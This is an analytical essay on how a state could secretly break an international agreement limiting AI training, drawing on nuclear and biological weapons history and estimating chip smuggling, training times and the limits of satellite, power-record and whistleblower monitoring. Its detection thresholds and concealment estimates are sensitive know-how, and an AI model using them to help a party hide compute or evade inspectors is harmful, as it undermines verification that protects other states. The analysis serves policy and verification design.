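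North Korea did much of what followed openly. It restarted the reactor and separated plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods stored since 1994. It showed some of the plutonium to visiting Americans in January 2004, declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and tested one on 9 October 2006. The explosion was smaller than North Korea had told China to expect. Outsiders couldn't tell how many bombs it had or how far the uranium work had gone, but they knew early on that it was making plutonium. The United States was preoccupied with Iraq, and any attack would have risked North Korean artillery fire on Seoul. China, which Narang considers North Korea's protector, preferred a nuclear neighbour to one that had collapsed.

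Protection from attack was at least part of North Korea's motive. After the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, North Korea said publicly that only a powerful deterrent could prevent such an attack. It hurried to separate the plutonium, the step that an attacker or a new agreement could most easily have blocked. It was then in less of a hurry to prove that it had a bomb, and spent much of the next three years in talks with the United States and neighbouring countries.

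The test brought United Nations sanctions within a week. Four months later, North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor in exchange for fuel oil. Nobody attacked the country after the test, but nobody had attacked it before the test either, so the bomb may have added little to the protection that its artillery and China already provided. North Korea did gain a weapon, which it has not given up under any later deal.

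### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A superpower can also hide a programme for reasons that have little to do with being attacked. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty and was one of its three depositaries, yet expanded its own biological weapons programme at the same time. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its agents included anthrax, plague and smallpox.

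In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly raised suspicions the following year, but Western scientists disagreed for over a decade about what had happened. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force.

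The Soviet Union wanted a permanent biological weapons capability and kept developing new weapons for as long as it could, so it doesn't seem to have been racing to finish. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, though they had given up their offensive programme in 1969.

Secret weapons did little to change how other states behaved, because they could not deter anyone who didn't know about them. Their discovery also changed less than one might expect. Britain and the United States complained in private and obtained visits to some sites, but they also wanted Soviet cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms cuts, and did not want to embarrass Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had little reason to fear an attack over the programme. Hiding the programme allowed it to keep its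 weapons while the treaty restrained everyone else. This may be a more realistic precedent than Iraq's for two superpowers bound by an AI agreement.

### Nuclear tests in 1958 and 1961

The clearest example is the open rush to test nuclear weapons before a halt in 1958. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to begin in Geneva. With that deadline set, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before it. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March after finishing a series of tests, but it resumed testing at the end of September and set off its last two bombs in the first days of November. The two countries and Britain conducted more than a hundred tests that year, about twice as many as in 1957.

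Each side wanted to learn as much as possible from tests before the halt, because a later ban couldn't take away what it had learned about how its weapons worked. They broke no agreement, and they weren't trying to make themselves safe from attack. An AI agreement that announced its starting date well in advance could cause a similar rush, since a developer might keep the weights of any model it finished in time.

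The halt lasted almost three years, although it never became a treaty. Eisenhower let the American pledge expire at the end of 1959 but promised to give notice before testing again. The Soviet Union said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The tests began so quickly that American officials were convinced the Soviet Union had been preparing for them during the talks.

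The United States answered with underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962, so the Soviet Union, which had prepared in advance, gained a lead of several months. Khrushchev wanted to display strength during a crisis over Berlin, and his designers wanted to try out new weapons. The tests served both purposes, but they did not stop the United States from responding in kind. American military leaders supported the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests only on the condition that the United States stay ready to resume them quickly if the Soviet Union broke it.

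### The conflict between speed and secrecy

Khrushchev could prepare quietly and still move fast because he already had the bombs, the test sites and the staff. A state that has to build those things usually can't do both. Narang's dates allow a rough comparison of sprinting and hiding. The six sprints lasted between four and nine years, with a median of about six. Five of the ten hiders spent at least ten years in hiding without getting a bomb, and Libya spent 22. South Africa took only about five years, but it had already worked on the technology as a hedger.

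Iraq is the best-documented example of a programme that slowed down to stay hidden. Its main enrichment method in the 1980s used large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. By 1991 the Iraqi version had produced only about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and almost none of the kind needed for a bomb. Narang argues that no competent scientist would have picked this method to maximise the chance of success. In his account, Saddam's one strategic instruction was to avoid detection, so the scientists kept their facilities inconspicuous, avoided foreign suppliers and worked in separate groups that could not freely share what they learned.

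Secrecy probably explains only part of the delay. Albright lists the reasons Iraq gave in its 1981 review of the options, and several concern what its engineers could manage. The method it chose was well described in published papers, much of the equipment could be made in Iraq, and it had no fast-moving parts. Centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, looked too difficult. Even with nothing to hide, Iraq might have started with the same technology, though it could then have hired more help.

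Iraq's later experience with centrifuges suggests that foreign help mattered a good deal. It started work on them in 1987, and progress was slow until German experts began supplying secret drawings, components and advice in 1988. About 20 Iraqis trained at a German company in 1989, where some slipped into restricted areas and copied the layout of the pipes. The programme then moved much faster but had also become more visible. The German government grew suspicious, and the company cancelled the courses planned for 1990.

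Taiwan was even less able to hide a weapons programme, because it is small and both the United States and China were watching it. It secretly pursued a nuclear bomb from 1974, and at one point inspectors found a concealed opening in the pond that held its spent reactor fuel. The programme continued until 1988, when a senior scientist who had been working for the CIA left the country and the United States made Taiwan shut it down.

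In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), Narang says he thinks the pressure to hide a programme helps the countries trying to stop it, because hiding "force[s] inefficiencies into the process" and gives them time to find it. The Iraqi crash programme and North Korea's withdrawal fit the same trade-off between secrecy and speed. Both governments tried to move quickly by using material they already had, and accepted that inspectors would know soon or immediately. Both relied on a slow response from other countries, but the response was slow only in North Korea's case.

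## Is a finished AI system harder to undo than one still being trained?

A finished AI model looks even harder to get rid of than a finished nuclear arsenal, since its owner can copy it and hide the copies almost anywhere. But unlike a stored bomb, which can still deter an enemy, a stored model does nothing until someone runs it, and newer models may soon surpass it. How much finishing the model changes the situation therefore depends partly on what state A, the violator in the hypothetical case, wants it for.

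### Copies and know-how

A two-terabyte file of weights takes about half an hour to copy over a ten-gigabit connection. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European data protection, counts weights among the releases that nobody can withdraw, even if the developer shared them with only one known partner.

Suppose B discovers the project and A agrees to delete the model. A would have a strong motive to keep a copy. Inspectors could watch A's staff wipe and crush the drives, but they wouldn't know whether someone had copied the model the week before. Even operators who want to delete something have a milder version of this problem. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a way to remove chosen training data from a model, and notes that erasing the data from one store does not show that it is gone from backups, saved checkpoints and other copies.

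Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly try to avoid having to prove that a model has been deleted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is difficult to monitor every running copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and watching it closely. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable, which could help by recording a hash (a short code computed from the data) of everything that enters or leaves. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and check it for signs of undisclosed work. They estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

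None of this helps with a covert data centre that never had taps, or with someone who carries a drive out of the door. In those cases, inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, which are three of the six ways of checking compliance that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but of unclear effectiveness, because a small, loyal group may be able to keep a secret. This is a bigger problem after training than before, because one person can hide a drive, while a large training run needs thousands of chips and the people to operate them.

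Even if A deleted every copy, its researchers would remember what had worked. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 10^24, the limit in their draft treaty, after about four years. The transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the FLOP required by a factor of about seven. The draft restricts research to stop this kind of progress, but A's scientists would already have done the research behind their model. Under such a ban, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), researchers would have to give up frontier work but could still run existing models for users, so the people who knew A's methods might keep working close to the chips.

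Much of this is also true before training ends. The compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every five months since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A run stopped halfway has therefore used as much compute as a full frontier run about five months earlier. The saved model would probably be weaker than the finished model from that earlier run, because developers do important tuning at the end. But A could copy it, and A's researchers would already have learned much of what they could from the run. If B stops A mid-training, B still has to worry about hidden copies, though of a weaker model.

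### What a model needs after training

To benefit much from a model, A has to run many copies of it for a long time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a state's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has for running them. So even if B can't find the weights, it may still be able to find A's chips or cut off their supply.

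A state able to train a model already has chips to run it on. *Counting AGIs* quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the resources used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies. As a rough calculation, training takes about 6 FLOP for each weight in use and each token (a word or part of one) of training data, while generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight. If A's chips get through 15 trillion tokens of training data in 100 days, they could in principle generate 45 trillion in the next 100, or about 5 million a second. Chips generate text much less efficiently than they train, but even a tenth of that rate would support about 35,000 copies, each writing ten words a second. If A had so few chips that the same training took nearly three years, it could run only about 3,500 copies.

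A would also have far fewer chips than everyone else combined. A report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million frontier agents at once. If A hid 1.5 percent of that capacity, the share the AI Futures Project thinks could stay hidden, it could run between half a million and 2.6 million. Its model would have to be much better than the permitted ones to make up for this.

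Some uses of a finished model need very little compute. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. Together they have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights if each takes up one byte. A could therefore run its forbidden model on unmonitored chips. It couldn't replace a research institute with so little compute, but it might use the model to look for a way into a foreign network.

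A could also run the model in its declared data centres and pretend it was a permitted one. Before the model exists, inspectors there mainly need to check that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training. Afterwards, they also need to know which model is running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, an agreement has to control the use of models as well as their training, and that this requires more invasive measures than their draft contains. This is a strong reason to think completion matters, because A wouldn't need to hide any more chips.

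### How quickly a lead shrinks

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast, though estimates of the speed vary widely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year and attributes about a threefold fall to better algorithms. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of answering a hard science question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate of 13-fold a year.

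Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that prices fell much more slowly. Adjusted for quality, they roughly halved over a year, and the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. Zhu measures prices across the whole market, whereas Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which is more relevant to a rival trying to match a particular capability. But these are all costs of running models, and a rival without a comparable model must first build one.

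The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose developers publish the weights, measures more directly how fast others catch up. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six or seven months, and a British government institute cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) puts it at between four and seven. These figures may be too low, since *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for directly. Even so, a secret model that led all others would probably lose its lead within a year if its rivals were free to compete.

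These lags are short because hundreds of companies are buying chips and copying one another's methods as fast as they can. Under an AI agreement, the lags would be longer. If B and everyone else had stopped training larger models, A's forbidden model would stay ahead for as long as they kept to the agreement, so their compliance would make a successful violation more valuable. B could resume development once it found out, but that might take years if it had let its data centres run down, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Plan A has less of this problem because its capability limit rises over time and would eventually pass the level reached by a modest violation.

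### Land, nuclear weapons and trained models

| | Land | Nuclear weapon | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the victim seize it back? | Yes, if it has the forces | Rarely, because the owner hides and guards it | No, since taking a copy leaves the owner with the original |
| Can the victim destroy it? | No, but it can drive out the occupier | Yes, if it can find it | Only the copies it can find |
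| Can inspectors verify that it is gone? | Yes, a withdrawal is easy to see | Largely, by examining weapons and accounting for nuclear material | No, they can only look for signs of a hidden copy |
| Can other states make it useless? | Partly, by isolating the territory | Hardly, short of a reliable defence | Partly, by cutting off chips or building something better |

A model differs from a bomb most in verification, because copying a model leaves no material missing. Every nuclear weapon contains several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and material that goes into a secret bomb is missing from somewhere else. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare its stock of enriched uranium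 with the operating records of the plant that had made it.

Weapons also have physical features that are hard to disguise. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. *If you can't trust then verify* reports that they also X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile when it left a Russian missile factory. A set of model weights can fit on a portable drive, so inspectors could not use size to rule out containers. Nuclear inspections can also fail, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

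B can, however, make a model useless to A more easily than it could a bomb. A bomb from 1945 would still destroy a city, whatever newer weapons its owner's enemies had. Much of a model's military and commercial value depends on its being better than other people's models. B could even remove A's lead by stealing a copy of the model, though the violation would remain. Land is also harder to make useless than a model. In 2014 Ukraine blocked the canal that supplied most of Crimea's fresh water, which badly damaged farming there, but Russia kept the peninsula and reopened the canal after its 2022 invasion.

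### Three things a finished model could give its owner

Finishing could give A a decisive advantage, a temporary lead or a bargaining chip, and its reason to hurry depends on which it expects.

If A expects a decisive advantage, almost all the value depends on finishing the model. B's response afterwards would matter little, so A might accept a high risk of being caught during training. A temporary lead is worth less, and its benefits take longer to arrive. A would have to use the model for months to develop weapons or improve its economy, and B could take away most of the benefit by reacting soon after the model was finished. In that case, A would have less reason to rush and more reason to keep its project secret.

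A finished model is a weak bargaining tool because B will offer much only for a concession it can verify, and A can't prove that it has deleted the weights. North Korea could trade the shutdown of its reactor for fuel oil because outsiders could see whether the reactor was running. A could offer to hand over its hidden chips instead, but it had those before it trained anything, so completing the run would add little to its bargaining power.

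The case for an early decisive advantage rests on the idea that superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on 6 percent of its compute. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals, for example through a cyberattack that wrecked their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still work. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat those weapons, perhaps by tracking submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down missiles.

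Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage requires a sudden leap in capability that undermines nuclear deterrence. If progress is gradual, rivals can keep up. In a July 2026 Epoch AI report, the economist Phil Trammell adds that even millions of automated researchers might not produce runaway progress, because there are limits to how far research can be divided up and the results combined. Epoch AI's index of the most capable models has risen steadily by 14 points a year since late 2024, although this doesn't rule out a later jump. A state would also have to build and test its missile defences or submarine trackers, which takes time and may be visible from outside. Cyberweapons need no factories, so subnuclear dominance could arrive much sooner than a strategic monopoly.

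A covert training run that goes only modestly beyond what others have therefore seems most likely to produce a temporary lead. The outcome is much less certain for a model that could do AI research by itself. A government that believed such a model would be decisive would have a reason to rush, even if that belief was wrong.

### Which threshold is hardest to undo

"Completion" could refer to the end of training, the first use of the model, or its first use in further AI research.

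The end of training is the least sharp of these, because a nearly finished model is almost as useful as a finished one. Once training ends, A has weights that B may never be able to account for, but B can still limit what A does with them if it can find or cut off most of A's chips. First use can cause harm that no later response can reverse. If A uses the model to steal military secrets or design a weapon, A keeps the results even if it loses the model. The harm is still limited to what the model has done so far.

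The use of a finished system in further AI research is probably the hardest to undo. Scher and colleagues warn that an AI system able to do much of the work of AI development could speed up the discovery of more efficient algorithms, which would compensate for restrictions on hardware. B would then have to deal with every successor as well as the original model, and cutting off A's chips would achieve less because the new algorithms would need fewer of them.

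## Could a state finish a forbidden training run before others noticed?

A state with a large hidden stock of chips could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in less than two hours, so other governments would almost certainly miss the run. They would have a better chance of finding the chips, because a stock that large takes months or years to gather, uses a lot of power and comes from a few factories. With known methods, they would probably miss a stock of a few hundred chips.

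### How long the run would take

Suppose A has hidden 500,000 H100-equivalents, about the number that a covert Chinese project has in one branch of the Plan A scenario. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at a precision common in training. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data, so suppose A gets 40 percent of that. Its stock then performs

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second,

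or about 5 × 10^26 in a month. At that rate A passes the draft's limit of 10^24 after 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. It passes the post-training ceiling of 10^23 in just over eight minutes.

Other proposals would allow larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its chips. Four set a hard limit on training: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The table shows how long chip stocks of different sizes would take to reach each limit if all the chips were used for one run.

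| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500 MW | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

At the higher speed per chip in Epoch AI's projection of an AI Manhattan Project, the times would be about a third as long.

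Breaking the limit would not by itself give A a powerful model. A run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, the size in Epoch AI's projection, would take A's 500,000 chips about 48 years. A would also need compute for the experiments that come before a large run.

From outside, a data centre training a model looks much like one answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell the two apart from power use and similar measurements if a determined government were running the site. Monitors who watched only for forbidden runs would therefore tend to discover them afterwards. To act in time, they have to catch A while it is still acquiring chips, putting up buildings, connecting power and hiring staff. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes two years to build. Even if A could build a 500-megawatt one much faster, B would have far longer to notice the construction than the training.

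### Counting the chips

Inspectors could in principle use production records to follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, because few companies control key steps in production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Scher and Thiergart recommend relying mainly on this kind of tracking, because secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors would still need access inside the countries under suspicion. For example, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, among the handful of companies that make cutting-edge chips.

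Records are less useful for tracking chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, including those attributed to China, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is not evidence that such a cluster exists.

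The bound is also looser than it looks, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell anyone where it is. Epoch AI has looked only for the largest data centres, and the sites in its catalogue hold only about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. Even when it has analysed a site completely, it may not know who uses it or how heavily, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A government with many known data centres might be able to break an agreement inside one of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could prevent that by using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and by cutting the site's power if doubts remained.

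### Finding the building

Satellites can find large data centres because chips give off heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

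Power records become less useful in the same way. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. That estimate is probably too low, but it still suggests there are few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use similar amounts. Monitors would also need electricity companies to cooperate, but they can use satellites without anyone's permission, which makes satellites more useful against a government that doesn't want to be watched.

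These limits assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors couldn't rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They note that their 10,000 figure rests on a single study of public data and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has nonetheless urged those agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI compute without other countries' help.

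The level of the training limit therefore matters a good deal. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a site too small for satellites to find would need at least eight years to break it, and some other source might well expose the project in that time. Under the MIRI draft's limit, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break it in a month. A lower limit forbids more of the dangerous models but is much harder to police. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites could share one run, so monitors may need to watch data centres with only a few thousand chips. As algorithms improve, the limit would also have to fall towards the amount of compute that undetectable sites can supply.

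Inspectors on the ground can find out much that images do not show. They can count chips, install cameras and check whether a building's equipment matches its declared purpose, but first they need to know where to go. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

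If satellites miss a site, people inside the project may be the best source of information about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, and paying whistleblowers as an American programme against securities fraud does. That programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues are unsure. Past weapons programmes give some support to both views. Vladimir Pasechnik and Hussein Kamel both exposed secret programmes, but Pasechnik defected 14 years after the biological weapons treaty came into force, and Kamel four years after Iraq's crash programme had ended. A defector who came forward that late could not help stop a training run.

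Monitors can use these methods to confirm what is at a site they know about and to lower their estimate of how large anything they have missed could plausibly be, but no combination of the methods can prove that a country has no hidden data centre.

### The estimates behind Plan A

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year in advance and that both governments act competently. Scott Alexander cites a figure of 1.5 percent, slightly above the top of this range. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that the United States finds them later. In the scenario branch with a covert project,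 the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

The United States might strongly suspect a diversion that falls within the estimate, even without unambiguous evidence, and an agreement could let it act on that suspicion. But a government might also explain away ambiguous evidence if acting on it would wreck the deal.

One member of the team estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The AI Futures Project similarly puts the chance of outright victory at under 10 percent. The odds are low in large part because the project would be slow. It would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. Its researchers would also struggle to use the best legal models for forbidden work, because monitors would watch how people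 used them.

A slow project also has to stay hidden for longer. If monitors had a 20 percent chance of finding it in any year, it would have about an 11 percent chance of going undetected for ten years, but an 89 percent chance of going undetected for six months. The 20 percent is only an illustration, but the comparison shows how much a low estimate of success depends on the project taking many years.

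One reader took the scenario to mean that the covert project would reach expert level in about 2043, and asked why it would need over a decade to do what the leading companies had been about a year from doing. Plan A's publication rule would also let the project read everything its rivals discovered. The team answered that progress depends mainly on compute, which the project lacks, and that regulators would steer legal research towards advances that need a lot of compute. Another critic argued that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might perform as many operations as a million or more human brains, so a more brain-like algorithm could make the hidden chips far more dangerous. The team replied that sudden breakthroughs that work with little compute have been rare. That forecast is reasonable, but it is weak reassurance if researchers, or AI systems doing research, would keep looking for such a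 breakthrough for a decade.

The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they remain substantially uncertain. They would worry much more if the deal began after AI had automated most AI research. They also think a hidden stock of 100,000 chips might give its owner little advantage under Plan A but a real one under a plan that dismantled the chip industry, because everyone else would have so few chips. Their confidence that no covert project would remain by 2040 relies partly on better lie detectors and on ways of checking AI systems without exposing private data, neither of which is ready.

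All this, including the 10 percent figure, assumes that the agreement lasts. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the team itself estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that happened, a covert project would no longer have to hide, and it would keep whatever lead it had gained.

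### Smuggled chips and early orders

Export controls provide some evidence about how many chips smugglers can get past a government that is trying to track them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

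Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seems to sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both rely partly on the same press reports.

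Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Nobody knows what share of all smuggling that represents. Epoch AI assumed a detection rate between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched only public records and found much less. It identified 56 restricted chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. It says these findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Prosecutors in the largest American criminal case allege diversions worth $2.5 billion.

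On this evidence, the AI Futures Project's range may be too low. Subtracting every chip in the public allegations from Epoch AI's median leaves about 360,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 percent of the world's stock.

The comparison is imperfect. Chinese law doesn't forbid the resale of restricted chips, so sellers could advertise them. The United States also had little means of tracking chips after export, whereas under an agreement like Plan A, both governments would track them from the factory. The smuggled chips went to many different buyers, while a covert project would need to gather a large number in one organisation. But the smugglers were mostly private traders, and a government hiding chips on its own territory would have far more power to keep inspectors away.

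Estimates of a country's total stock of AI chips are too rough to expose a diversion of this size. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates for China, both of roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million at the end of 2025. The difference of about 800,000 is larger than the covert project's entire stock in the scenario, though some of it may come from the estimates' different dates.

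Companies have also bought chips and parts before a restriction took effect. News of planned American controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before they came into force in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to the Institute for Progress. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to export, in the first three months of 2025. A source in KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* said Nvidia shipped several billion dollars' worth before new American restrictions in April. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for H20s, the full $16 billion would have bought about 195,000 H100-equivalents.

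These buyers were responding to an expected shortage, not preparing to cheat on a treaty. But negotiations over an AI agreement would probably last longer than six months and attract more attention than a plan for export controls, so the AI Futures Project's assumption that a diversion could begin a year in advance seems realistic. However, early purchases leave ordinary sales records, which inspectors could later compare with the chips a country declares.

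### Research that needs few chips

A state could also put off the large training run and first work secretly on better algorithms, which would be much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP of computation. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days, and no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

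Researchers still need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale. Many ideas that do well in small tests fail in big ones, and some of the most valuable advances help much more in large models. A government doing this work in secret might therefore collect a long list of promising methods without knowing which would work at scale. It could then test them quickly if the agreement collapsed, or use them to reduce the compute needed for a covert run.

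Monitors might do better to watch the people who can do such research, who perhaps number in the tens of thousands. They could interview these researchers, look for changes of employer and follow what they publish. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. This guess is openly speculative and applies better to companies and universities than to scientists whose government has ordered them to break the rules.

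AI systems may soon do much of the work of AI research. Copies of an AI system would be harder for monitors to find than human experts, especially if the system could run on ordinary computers. But intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of scientists. Inspectors could also test the models in declared data centres for unexplained improvements, which might be the first sign of secret research.

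### Why a state might refuse inspectors

Inspectors could answer many of these questions if A let them go anywhere, but A may have good reasons to refuse even if it is keeping to the agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring thorough enough to show a state is complying can also help a rival attack it. If the access that would satisfy B would also make A too vulnerable, the two will keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

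One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 war. American intelligence used the United Nations inspections there to eavesdrop on the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those organisations. Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, but it was right to fear what they might pass on.

In AI, how much transparency conflicts with security depends on what inspectors have to see. Counting the chips in a large data centre reveals little, since satellites can already show a rival where it is. Checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive, because it could expose a company's code, its model weights or military work. Searching for hidden sites may be the most difficult, because a covert project could be on a military base or in an intelligence facility, which an honest government would also want to keep closed. If a state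 turns inspectors away from such a site, its rival learns very little about whether that state is cheating.

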